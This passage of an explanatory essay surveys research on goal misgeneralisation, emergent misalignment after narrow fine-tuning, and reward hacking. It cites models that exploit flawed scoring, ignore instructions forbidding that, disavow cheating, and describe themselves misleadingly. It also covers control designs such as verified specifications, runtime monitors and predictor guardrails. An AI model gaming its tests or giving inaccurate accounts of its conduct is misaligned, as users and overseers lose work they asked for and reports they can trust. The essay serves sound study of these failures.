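1 / (1 + 10^(−(*V*A − *V*B)/400)),

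so a lead of 200 points means that the agent should choose A about 76% of the time. For pairs that the researchers had not used to calculate the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of cases.

The agents' preferences depended on their whole training history. Agents still valued features of their first object after the second stage, even when the second object lacked them. If both objects were red, for example, the agents came to value red more strongly and learned less about the new shape.

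Brown and Young account for these effects with a simple model. An agent's history determines a short list of numbers *w*, and an object with features φ has the value φ · *Sw*. The matrix *S* describes how quickly each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects others. If a stage of training runs to completion with no other objects present, it changes *w* to

*w* + [(1/τ − φ · *Sw*) / ‖*S*ᵀφ‖²] *S*ᵀφ,

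where τ is a constant that sets how strongly the agent comes to value its goal. The formula adds just enough value to the features of the current object to bring their total to 1/τ.

In an invented example, all features start at zero and learn equally fast without affecting one another, and the total has to reach 2:

| Feature | After training on a red cross | After further training on a red ring | After training only on a red ring |
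|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ring | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

After the first stage, a red ring is already worth 1 because it is red, so the second stage has to add only 1 more, which red and ring share equally. The red ring is now worth 2, but a red cross is worth 2.5. The agent has learned to reach red rings when they are the only objects in the maze, but it would choose a red cross if it saw both.

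Brown and Young fitted a model with a single set of 57 parameters to 298 agents, including some whose training mazes contained a second object that earned no reward. When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order has a real effect but not a large one. They trained each agent only once and used a single type of network, so it is unclear how far the results extend.

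In these mazes, agents usually generalised more by shape than by colour, whereas the agent that chose the yellow gem over the red line had generalised by colour. The two studies used different networks, pictures, colours and shapes, and any of these differences could explain the discrepancy. These conflicting results show how hard it is to predict which proxy an agent will learn.

All of Brown and Young's agents operated in mazes with the same rules, so they could have learned the same facts about walls and movement and still had different preferences. The experiment comes close to holding the environment fixed and varying only the goal, though it does not measure how accurate the agents' knowledge was.

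### Whether the agents knew about the object they ignored

An agent that gets past enemies in a level it has never seen must have some information about how enemies behave. This is indirect evidence of an accurate world model, but only of the parts the agent needs for its behaviour. An agent can run to the end of every level without representing the coin. The theorems of Richens and Everitt would not guarantee that such an agent represents the coin, because they cover only the causes of whatever the agent is pursuing.

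Langosco and colleagues found signs that the coin had little influence on their CoinRun agent. The agent had an *actor*, which chose its actions, and a *critic*, which predicted future reward. Across 950 images, the critic predicted much more reward near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic predicted the most reward just before the wall, but the actor ran through it in all 114 cases in which it got that far. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different proxies for reaching the coin. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible to their own agent, it earned almost exactly the same reward as before.

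A supporter of the structural approach could reasonably say that this agent had a bad model, since its critic predicted reward where there was none. An agent with the right causal model would know that the coin, not the wall, produces the reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that some methods for learning stable relationships across varied environments might help an agent find the true cause of its reward. This could prevent some cases of goal misgeneralisation. But to learn which one causes the reward, the agent would need levels where the coin and the wall are apart, and training on a small number of such levels had already changed its behaviour without any special method.

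The maze-solving mouse is a better test because researchers have studied its network in detail. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network has 3.5 million parameters and was trained in mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. In mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes goes to the top-right corner instead.

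The network does represent where the cheese is. In one experiment, researchers replaced the activity of certain channels (groups of units that respond to the same pattern in different places) with activity from another maze. The mouse behaved much as before if the cheese was at the same coordinates in both mazes, but its behaviour changed considerably if the coordinates differed. The online post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* reports that changing one of the network's tens of thousands of activations could draw the mouse to a chosen place nearby, though this worked reliably only for places in the upper right of the maze.

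Turner's team also changed the mouse's behaviour using a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activity in the same maze with and without cheese. When they subtracted this vector from the network's activity, the mouse ignored the cheese. When they added another vector, the "top right vector", the mouse was drawn towards that corner. The two could be combined, which suggests that the attractions to cheese and to the corner are at least partly separate inside the network.

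A student project, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, looked at the last layer of the network that processes the image. Many of that layer's channels have a simple meaning, such as "go up" or "go left". Following these directions led to the cheese when it was in the top right region, but often led to the top right even when the cheese was elsewhere. So the network can represent the location of the cheese and still produce directions to somewhere else.

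One reader asked why the researchers described a channel that tracks the cheese as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. The experiments do not show which description is right, because giving a cheese-seeking mouse a false belief about the location would redirect it, and so would changing a motive to go to a particular place. Both interpretations support the claim that knowledge does not determine a goal, because the network had the information about the cheese and the mouse often went to the corner anyway.

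This is only one network, and tracking the cheese was useful in training because the cheese moved around. A mouse that had always found the cheese in exactly the same corner might never have learned to represent it. The case shows that an agent can represent an object and still neglect it, but not that all misgeneralising agents do.

Similar studies of other agents are at an early stage. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined a language model navigating a grid. The model's internal states held a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and its goal, and its actions were broadly consistent with this map. The paper notes that there is still no established method for working out an agent's goal, and argues that behavioural tests need support from studies of the agent's internal states.

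Some behaviour that looks like a wrong goal does come from false beliefs. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied planning agents that generate possible future situations and try to reach them. Most of these agents accepted their targets without checking whether they were reachable. Zhao added a component that learned to reject impossible targets, and the agents' performance improved significantly. An observer who saw only such an agent's odd route might conclude that it had the wrong goal, even though a better model of what was possible would have corrected the route.

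### Goals or habits

Perhaps these agents do not have goals at all. The CoinRun agent may have only a habit of moving right, which would explain why it went through the permeable wall and kept going. The mouse also looks less like a careful planner, because whether it goes to the cheese depends on the straight-line distance as well as the length of the route, even though it can see the whole maze. An agent that chases pictures of keys in the corner of the screen does not seem to have a clear idea of what keys are for.

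A goal can also misgeneralise in a system that is plainly a set of rules. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of tests on its observations that ends in an action. In training, the agent had to avoid lava and reach a goal that was always in the top right corner. Because people can read the tree, the case study could use it to detect goal misgeneralisation, and we need not suppose that the tree contained a desire for the corner. Training with random positions for the goal and the lava then produced a tree that solved the new layouts.

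Shah and colleagues answer this objection by pointing out that their definition does not require an internal representation of a goal or a desire to pursue it. A system has misgeneralised if it is capable of the intended task but competently performs another. This definition is enough for many practical purposes. For example, the partner-following agent incurred penalties whether it wanted to follow its partner or did so out of habit.

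Langosco and colleagues' definition goes further, because it directly compares pursuing a goal with following a rule. But in their grid test, they considered only rules for reacting to the single square in front of the device. A goal can easily explain a path better than a rule that simple. A more complex rule, such as heading for the top right and going round any walls, might have explained the same path just as well.

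Some researchers doubt that there is a fact about what goal a network has. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. Another program could not identify from the networks' parameters which task each had learned. The paper argues that so many different networks can realise the same goal that most pairs of goals are impossible to tell apart in this way. This is a good reason to be wary of reading goals directly from a network's parameters. However, the small networks sorted points into groups and did not act in an environment. In the studies of the maze-solving mouse, researchers examined the network's activity while it was choosing its moves, and could predictably change those moves by intervening.

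Whether an agent has goals or habits matters more for the argument about world models than for the definitions. If the CoinRun agent has only a habit of moving right, it is evidence for the weaker claim that correct rewards and skilful behaviour in training do not ensure the intended behaviour after a shift. It is not an example of an agent that understands its world and wants the wrong thing.

Some small agents can plan as well as follow habits. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, plans internally. Researchers could run a more direct test by training a network like this with a reward that fits two goals, measuring how well it predicts the effects of its moves, and seeing whether improving those predictions makes it any more likely to pursue the intended goal.

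## Whether language models pursue what they understand to be wanted

Capable language models are a good test of whether a system that understands an intention also acts on it, because they can usually explain what a user wants and why a shortcut would disappoint her. Researchers can ask a language model what it has understood, whereas they had to search the network of the mouse in the maze for signs that it had noticed the cheese.

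### Knowing what people want and caring about it

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, warns that making AI systems smarter would not necessarily stop them from misbehaving. If the goal is to make people happy, GPT-4 could already explain why isolating people and drugging them with opioids does not count, and Soares expects more powerful systems to understand this too. But teaching a system what people mean by happiness is separate from rewarding it for making people happy. The system may learn to explain the concept perfectly and still pursue something else that earned the same reward.

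A language model may not pursue a single goal. It might have several drives that together happened to make people happy in training, much as human drives once led people to have many children. People now understand evolution and still use contraception, because their drives were never connected to the idea of reproductive success.

Carlsmith, in an essay that criticises the book, agrees that a system can know what honesty means without being motivated by it. But he thinks early understanding makes the motive more likely. Language models first learn to predict a vast amount of human writing, so they have concepts like honesty and helpfulness before developers start to reward their behaviour. Later training can then tie the models' motives to those concepts. Natural selection could not do this with genetic fitness, because humans had no concept of it until recently.

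Carlsmith also thinks pessimists weigh the evidence unevenly. If the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed that alignment is hard, the scarcity of similar episodes since should count as evidence that it is easier. He thinks fairly basic training has produced good conduct that carries over fairly well to new situations.

His standard for success is lower than the one Soares has in mind. He does not want an AI whose goals people could trust it to pursue without limit. He wants one that follows instructions and refuses to deceive people or seize power, even if its reasons are strange. Image classifiers make some mistakes no human would make, and people still find them useful. He does concede that the motives of current systems may turn out to be quite alien, and that relying on such motives in systems smarter than people would be extremely dangerous. (Carlsmith was about to join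 the AI developer Anthropic when he wrote this, and was speaking only for himself.)

Neither thinks knowledge guarantees the right motive, but they disagree about how often a system that starts with human concepts will end up with motives that match them. Experiments can provide some evidence on that.

### Finding the value behind a choice

Before a model can act on what someone wants, it has to work out what that is. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with examples that fit two explanations. Suppose a user always chooses an AI assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. She might care about avoiding harm, or she might just like formal writing. The model then has to predict whether she will choose a harm-avoiding assistant that writes informally or a fair one that writes formally.

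The researchers paired 11 values, such as loyalty to promises and respect for tradition, with 20 superficial preferences, and set the choices in eight areas of life, including healthcare and finance. Each model saw 5, 20 or 40 of a user's past choices before making a prediction. Across nine models and 104,725 answers, the prediction followed the value only 30% of the time. Random guessing would have given 50%, so the models tended to predict from the superficial preference instead.

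Several changes that might have helped made little difference:

- The score was about the same after 40 examples as after 5.
- Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones from the same family.
- When the prompt told models to follow the user's underlying values and not her shallow preferences, the score rose only to 33%.
- When it told them to reason step by step, the score fell to 25%.

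In a separate check, the researchers told models which value the user preferred and asked which of two options she would choose. The models picked the option with that value 95% of the time, compared with 91% for people. So the models could apply a value once told it, but had trouble inferring it from the user's choices.

Both explanations fit every example, as in the CoinRun levels where the coin is always beside the wall, so the result shows which one the models default to. The value may not always be the better guess. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that people do not always choose by their values, and that a perfect overlap between value and style is a worst case.

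The benchmark measures how well models predict someone else's choices from a prompt, so it is evidence about their understanding, not their own aims. It weakens the assumption that language models reliably understand what people want, though all nine models tested date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones may do better.

### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

Researchers can study a model's own conduct by changing its training slightly and seeing what else changes. In 2025 Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. These were 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), models trained this way praise dictators and recommend crimes when answering questions unrelated to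 code. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

The researchers' model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on one set of eight questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how common the behaviour was, because the researchers chose the other eight afterwards for their interesting results.

The researchers also fine-tuned a model on the same flawed code presented as material for a security course. Like the first model, it learned to write insecure code, but the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The difference seems to lie in what the examples implied about the assistant, which had a good reason to write flawed code for a class but none to slip it into a customer's program.

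The effect is not limited to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced it in GPT-4o and found that incorrect advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance caused more misalignment than code did. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how general the effect is. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and separate copies on secure code so that they could subtract any harm caused by fine-tuning itself. One prompt began a sentence about what the writer would do after a betrayal. A model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

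GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the 12 open models did so in both of their training runs, and these were very large, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned in one of their two runs. On average, models had learned 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, the researchers could have avoided it by stopping early and still kept at least 90% of the skill. Emergent misalignment is therefore real, but developers can often prevent it, at least when they know to look for it.

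*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two models with the same overall misalignment score can misbehave in entirely different ways, and proposes measuring eight kinds of misconduct separately. Without that breakdown, it is hard to tell what a misaligned model is pursuing, or whether it is pursuing anything in particular.

### Whether the models still knew better

The rate of misaligned answers measures a model's behaviour, but does not show whether its knowledge survived fine-tuning. A model that had lost its knowledge of what is true or harmful would not be an example of one that misbehaves despite having that knowledge.

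In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues checked a model's knowledge of facts before and after training. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on harmless but false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. An answer at the lowest level might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one at the highest might say it floats in the Gulf of Mexico. When the false answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the lowest level to over 60% at the highest. Fine-tuning on correct answers did not have this effect.

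The researchers then compared three signs of what the trained models believed. When the models answered new questions freely, their answers were as wrong as those in their training data. In multiple-choice questions, they still assigned a higher probability to the true answer. The results from a probe that reads truthfulness from internal states were less clear, because the probe became worse at distinguishing false answers from the truth as the training data became more wrong. The models lost little of their general ability, so ignorance is a poor explanation for their wrong answers, but the probe results suggest that the training had some effect on their beliefs.

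A second experiment changed one fact at a time. For each of 12 facts, the researchers generated false training answers in two ways. In the first, they instructed the model to assert a false claim and never admit that it was false. In the second, they described a world where the claim was true and what had followed from it. They removed these instructions before the fine-tuning, so both sets of answers taught the model to state the same falsehood. The answers based on the described world caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

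The probe results suggest that the misalignment comes at least partly from a conflict between what a model believes and what it was trained to state. Among models trained on the first set, the more strongly a model's internal states still favoured the truth, the more misaligned its answers were. The correlation was 0.96, excluding one fact that did not fit the pattern. The experiments covered only twelve facts, and the two sets differ in wording as well as in how convincing they are, so the conflict may not be the whole cause. Even so, models with more accurate beliefs about the fact behaved worse in these experiments, which counts against the expectation that an accurate picture of the world brings good conduct.

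It also conflicts with the finding that subtly wrong advice does slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice. This may be because the advice was dangerous and the trivia was not. A subtle mistake in medical advice may look like an attempt to do harm, while a subtle mistake about the Eiffel Tower looks like an accident.

All of this concerns knowledge of facts, but it is more relevant whether the models still knew that their conduct was bad. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, and asked the models to rate themselves on scales such as harmless to harmful. The misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful than the original models rated themselves. Across 15 models,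 the correlation between a model's rating of itself and the measured harmfulness of its answers was 0.79. On this evidence, a model can behave badly and still describe its behaviour fairly accurately.

However, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that the accuracy of such descriptions depends on the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad examples and asked each resulting model whether it was more like an aligned AI system or a misaligned one:

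| Fine-tuning data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, medical or sports advice | 96–100% of the time | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | Never | 65% |
| Bad legal advice | Never | 92% |
| Bad security advice | Never | 97% |

The model trained on insecure code also recognised 97% of its own safe answers but only 14% of its most harmful ones. It behaved as though it knew what a good assistant would write and believed it was one. Weckauff and colleagues warn that even a model's accurate descriptions of itself may not come from examining its own states. A model that has taken on the role of a villain may call itself a villain because the role requires it.

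Changing a model's internal states gives evidence that does not depend on what the model says about itself. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then pushed the fine-tuned model's internal states in a direction associated with honesty, which they had extracted from the model before fine-tuning. Its honesty score rose to 79.4% and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 24.2%. The direction still worked after fine-tuning, which suggests that the model had kept its representation of honesty but was relying on it less.

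### What spreads from the narrow task

Researchers disagree about why the misconduct spreads, and the answer affects the dispute between Soares and Carlsmith. One explanation is that a language model has learned to imitate many kinds of author and treats the bad examples as evidence about which kind to imitate. Someone who hides flaws in a customer's code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, so the model's answers to other questions change too.

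*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this explanation. The researchers found a small set of directions in a model's internal states that existed before any fine-tuning and seemed to represent the speaker's character. When they removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. When they strengthened them in a model that had never seen the bad examples, the rate rose to as much as 45.4%.

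If this is right, the model's idea of a bad person determined what it learned from the bad code, and Carlsmith is correct that human concepts structure how a model's motives develop. Carlsmith counts shifts between recognisably human characters among the ways current models misbehave, and he finds them less worrying than the pursuit of goals no human would have. But the same mechanism can lead a model towards bad conduct as easily as good. Having the concept of honesty helps a model learn to be honest, but it also lets the model learn to be thoroughly dishonest from a few thousand examples.

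Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the comparison with a change of character. They could predict misconduct from the original model's internal states. The closer a question was to the average training example, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misconduct. They also found no single direction of misalignment that carried over from one fine-tuned model to another. On this account, the model has learned a habit that extends to similar questions, and it may not have acquired a new aim.

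The bad conduct may also predate the fine-tuning. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared three versions of a Qwen model: one trained only to predict text, one then trained to be helpful and safe, and one fine-tuned on insecure code. The safe version gave harmful answers a very low probability. The other two gave them much higher probabilities, similar to each other, as if the fine-tuning had undone the safety training. This is compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that the models that were best aligned at the start lost the most alignment.

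These explanations are partly compatible, because a model could lose its safety training and fall back on a less pleasant character it already knew how to imitate. None of them explains the misconduct as a result of the model learning something false about what people want.

### Models that cheat and disavow cheating

Misconduct also appears in models whose developers did not try to produce it. The clearest reports concern *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is scored. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, gave models from several developers programming and AI research tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited faults in a task's scoring or set-up instead of solving the problem.

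METR concluded that the models had not misunderstood the tasks. The models showed that they knew their behaviour was not what users intended, and they disavowed cheating when asked about it. METR had also tested the tasks on people and AI agents beforehand to make sure the instructions were clear. It concluded that the models seemed to be misaligned with the user's goals. Judging by their behaviour, they were pursuing a high score.

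This is the best observational evidence for the distinction Soares draws, but a question about cheating reminds a model that cheating is wrong, and the task itself may not have. The models may simply have failed to apply what they knew, as a driver who can explain in an exam why she should check her mirrors may still forget to do it in traffic. If that had been the only problem, a reminder in the instructions should have helped.

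Language models have not always pursued what they understood to be wanted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) includes a comparison of different prompts. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 95% with a prompt that asked for a solution using only methods the task's designer had probably intended. The increase could be due to chance if there were few runs, but an effective reminder should have reduced the rate substantially.

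*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* compared five models from 2024 and 2025 in four situations, including a game of chess and a threatened shutdown. OpenAI's o3 gamed the task most often, and often even when its instructions forbade it. Among Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 did this more than either the older Claude 3.5 or the newer Claude Opus 4. If poor understanding caused this behaviour, it should have declined steadily as the models improved. The pattern fits better with differences in how developers trained each model, although another language model judged the results and may have made mistakes.

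These cases show that a model can describe what its user wants and then do something else. They do not support the fear that models have bizarre goals, because people can easily recognise a drive to complete tasks or get high scores. Carlsmith makes this point about misbehaving models in general.

### Good conduct that carries over

Most evidence that trained values generalise as intended is less systematic than the evidence of failure. Carlsmith relies mainly on everyday experience with models that behave acceptably on requests their developers could not have foreseen. That experience is extensive, and it would be a mistake to ignore it because successes are not reported the way failures are. But it does not show how much a user's request differed from anything in training. Carlsmith also acknowledges that the generalisation is imperfect.

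The studies of emergent misalignment contain some better-controlled evidence. Vaugrante and colleagues gave their unmodified models 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, prejudice and dangerous advice, generated ten answers to each, and counted only the worst. Average harmfulness was about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' training in good conduct therefore held up well under provocation, though some of the prompts may have resembled ones the developers had used.

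The same study tested whether good examples spread as bad ones do. After the 800 wrong trivia answers had made the largest GPT-4.1 model misaligned, the researchers fine-tuned it again on correct answers to the same questions. Its harmfulness score fell from 0.80 to 0.18, although trivia has nothing to do with crime or self-harm. The two smaller models improved less. When the smallest model trained on insecure code was retrained on secure code, its score rose slightly, from 0.21 to 0.23.

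Here, narrow training in good conduct carried over broadly. This supports Carlsmith's view that models organise conduct around general concepts, since a few hundred right answers apparently moved the model back towards being a good assistant. It is weaker evidence that developers could produce good conduct from scratch, because those answers may only have restored what much more extensive earlier training had established.

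Schreiber and Goldstein's results support a similar reading. Training on thousands of examples of insecure code did not produce consistent misalignment in 10 of their 12 open models, so good conduct is often more robust than the striking examples suggest. The two exceptions are a concern because they were among the largest models, which developers are more likely to use for important work.

### Three causes that look alike

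A company might ask a coding assistant to repair a program and get code that passes the company's tests without repairing anything. This could happen for at least three reasons.

An assistant that does the wrong thing may have misunderstood the request. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a customer who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. She expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it empties her current account at once and she incurs overdraft fees. The researchers tested open models on planning puzzles where a simulated user had stated only some of her goals. The models saw the plan she expected and had to infer the rest of her goals. None of them asked a question unless told to. In the best results, Qwen3.5-27B found 75% of the hidden goals in puzzles about planetary rovers, but found all of them in only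 56% of those puzzles. In puzzles about satellites, it found them all only 15% of the time. Letting the models ask questions helped a great deal in some kinds of puzzle.

A second possibility is that training rewarded the bad conduct. MIRI's report describes a harmless case at OpenAI, where a model that scored answers during training gave higher marks to those that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained on these scores learned to mention them, and their answers were then used to train later models, which did the same. The models learned exactly what earned high scores, so this was not a failure of generalisation. Similarly, if a coding assistant was trained on tasks where it could easily earn full marks by fooling the tests, its developers taught it to cheat.

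The third is goal misgeneralisation. Even if the assistant earned all its rewards on tasks where it could pass the tests only by repairing the program, it could still have learned to aim at passing tests. This would show only when it met tests that it could pass without repairing the program.

| Cause | What training rewarded | What the assistant answers when asked what the company wants | Effect of a clearer request |
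|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | Real repairs | Something other than a real repair | It should help |
| A reward that favoured cheating | Passing the tests by any means | A real repair | It may not help |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Real repairs, which always passed the tests | A real repair | It may not help |

METR's observations are strong evidence against misunderstanding in the cases it examined, because the models knew what users wanted and the instructions were clear. But the last two rows of the table differ only in what happened during training, which outside testers usually can't check because they see only the finished model and the developer keeps the training tasks and scores private. Even the developer may not know which of millions of training tasks had tests the model could pass by cheating, since a scorer that missed the cheating would have left no record of it.

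The causes can also combine. If 1% of the practice tasks rewarded cheating, the model might learn from those to aim for high scores and then extend that aim to tasks where no reward had favoured it. The emergent misalignment experiments show this combination. The training examples directly taught the models to write insecure code, but no example taught them to praise dictators. Researchers can separate what the examples taught from what the models extended because they chose the examples and trained matching copies on secure code.

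Incident reports rarely include such a comparison. They usually describe one model after the event and what it wrote when questioned, and Weckauff and colleagues' results show how misleading a model's account of itself can be. A developer could learn more by training two copies of the same model, one on the original practice tasks and one on versions with every known flaw in the tests repaired. If the second copy stopped cheating, the flawed rewards probably caused the cheating. If it still cheated whenever it later met tests it could cheat on, and could explain what the company wanted, goal misgeneralisation would be the more likely cause.

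## Proposals that build on an accurate world model

If a coding assistant understands exactly what a company wants and cheats anyway, its developers gain little by teaching it more about the company. They have to connect its knowledge to its behaviour. Researchers have proposed several designs that are built around an accurate world model and add a way to determine the AI's objective.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe. Yu divides the use of a world model into six stages, and predicting the results of actions belongs to only one of them. Another is evaluation, where a system can correctly predict a bad outcome and still give it a high score.

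### A proof that the system obeys a rule

*Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, and the *safety specification* describes mathematically which of those effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Other people can check the proof.

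The system's own goal is not on this list. If the proof is sound and the model accurate, the system will stay within the specification whether it has the intended goal or a proxy. The design limits what a system with the wrong goal can do, so it doesn't have to prevent goal misgeneralisation. The specification does have to cover everything people want to protect.

Suppose a warehouse wants its robot forklift to obey the rule "no one is harmed". The forklift's world model contains the positions and speeds of bodies, the forces on them, and which bodies are people. It has no variable for harm, so somebody has to build one from the variables it does have. A first attempt might be:

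*P*(some person experiences a force above 150 newtons in the next hour) ≤ 1/1,000,000.

The verifier can work with this, because every term refers to something in the model. But even if it proves that the forklift meets the limit, the forklift may still puncture a drum of solvent and leave a worker breathing the fumes. The proof would still be correct, because no force exceeds 150 newtons. A better world model could include the air in the building and predict the fumes exactly, but that would not help while the rule mentions only forces. The designers could add a limit on fumes, and later a ban on blocking fire exits. Each would improve the rule, but would come from people's ideas of what harm is.

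The rule is also too strict, because a worker may fall off a ladder while the forklift is parked at the other end of the building, which the forklift can't prevent. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives a form of specification that avoids this problem by limiting the probability of harm relative to what it would have been if the system had done nothing. If 100 workers in a million would be injured in an hour anyway, the forklift has to keep the number close to 100.

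To calculate that baseline, the designers need a structural model, one that remains correct when someone switches the forklift off. The structural approach therefore contributes directly to this kind of guarantee. But choosing this baseline involves a judgement. By this measure, a forklift does no harm if it stays parked when it could have held up a collapsing shelf, and people may disagree about whether that is good enough.

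Designers could use a program to translate the rule from ordinary language into a formal specification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that such programs usually get the syntax right but often get the meaning wrong. For example, a program might turn "no one is harmed" into "no one is injured at the end of the hour", which allows any injury that heals before the hour ends. The verifier would then prove the wrong property, and the warehouse's staff would wrongly believe they were safe.

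The survey also found that the only method in commercial use is runtime monitoring, which checks a system's actions while it runs. Its guarantees cover only the next step or the next few, which may not be far enough ahead. In one study of AI agents that carry out transactions, intercepting most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably result in the agents completing their tasks safely.

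World models with formal guarantees also remain hard to construct, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists them as a research goal. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents should learn such models as they act. It cites partial results, such as existing methods for training some simplified models and measuring how far they depart from the detailed environment.

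Proofs of this kind have worked best for software. In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, attackers made a sustained effort to break into real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Ammann reports that the formally verified components, including seL4, the small core of an operating system, withstood the attacks. A rule about software can refer directly to the program's own memory and messages, so the people who write it have less to translate than the forklift's designers. However, the effort needed for such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the system.

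The largest project to develop the idea is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched at ARIA, a British research agency. It aimed to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical fields, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should affect the world only through a verified "gatekeeper". AI then advanced faster than ARIA had expected. By May 2026 Ammann, who had taken over as director, thought timely international agreement less likely. The programme had cancelled its £18 million strand on machine learning and moved the money into verification tools. ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical processes, and now concentrates on cybersecurity.

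Ammann expects AI systems to take over much of the work of finding proofs, since a small trusted program can check a proof that was very hard to find. People would then mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions behind them. The programme is funding tools to help people write and audit these, and research on how the groups affected by a system could agree on acceptable risks. This work takes a lot of human effort even in a narrow field. One team modelling pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people who work in them.

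### A predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building a system that does not pursue goals. Their *Scientist AI* has a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions.

One use for the Scientist AI is as a guardrail. Suppose an AI agent that manages a hospital's computers proposes to delete some old files. Before the agent can act, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of harms such as the loss of a patient's records. If the risk is above a limit people have chosen, the guardrail blocks the action.

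A predictor that is not an agent has no aims in the world, so it has no proxy goal to pursue there and nothing to gain by seizing control of a reward. Bengio and colleagues would also train it to explain what people say and do rather than imitate it, as most language models learn to do. The training objective would not depend on the predictor's effects on the world, so the predictor could not improve its score by making its predictions come true. Predictions can still affect what they predict, as when a published election forecast changes how people vote. To avoid this, users would ask what would happen in a world where the predictor did not exist or had no influence.

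The design also handles ambiguity better than ordinary training does. If two theories fit the data equally well, the predictor is supposed to divide its probability between them, whereas ordinary training may settle on either one without anyone noticing. Bengio and colleagues say that their training objective has a single best solution, which the system should approach as it gets more computing power, so they expect it to become safer with scale. But when the data leave a question open, the best solution still divides its probability among the possible answers, and more computing power will not change that.

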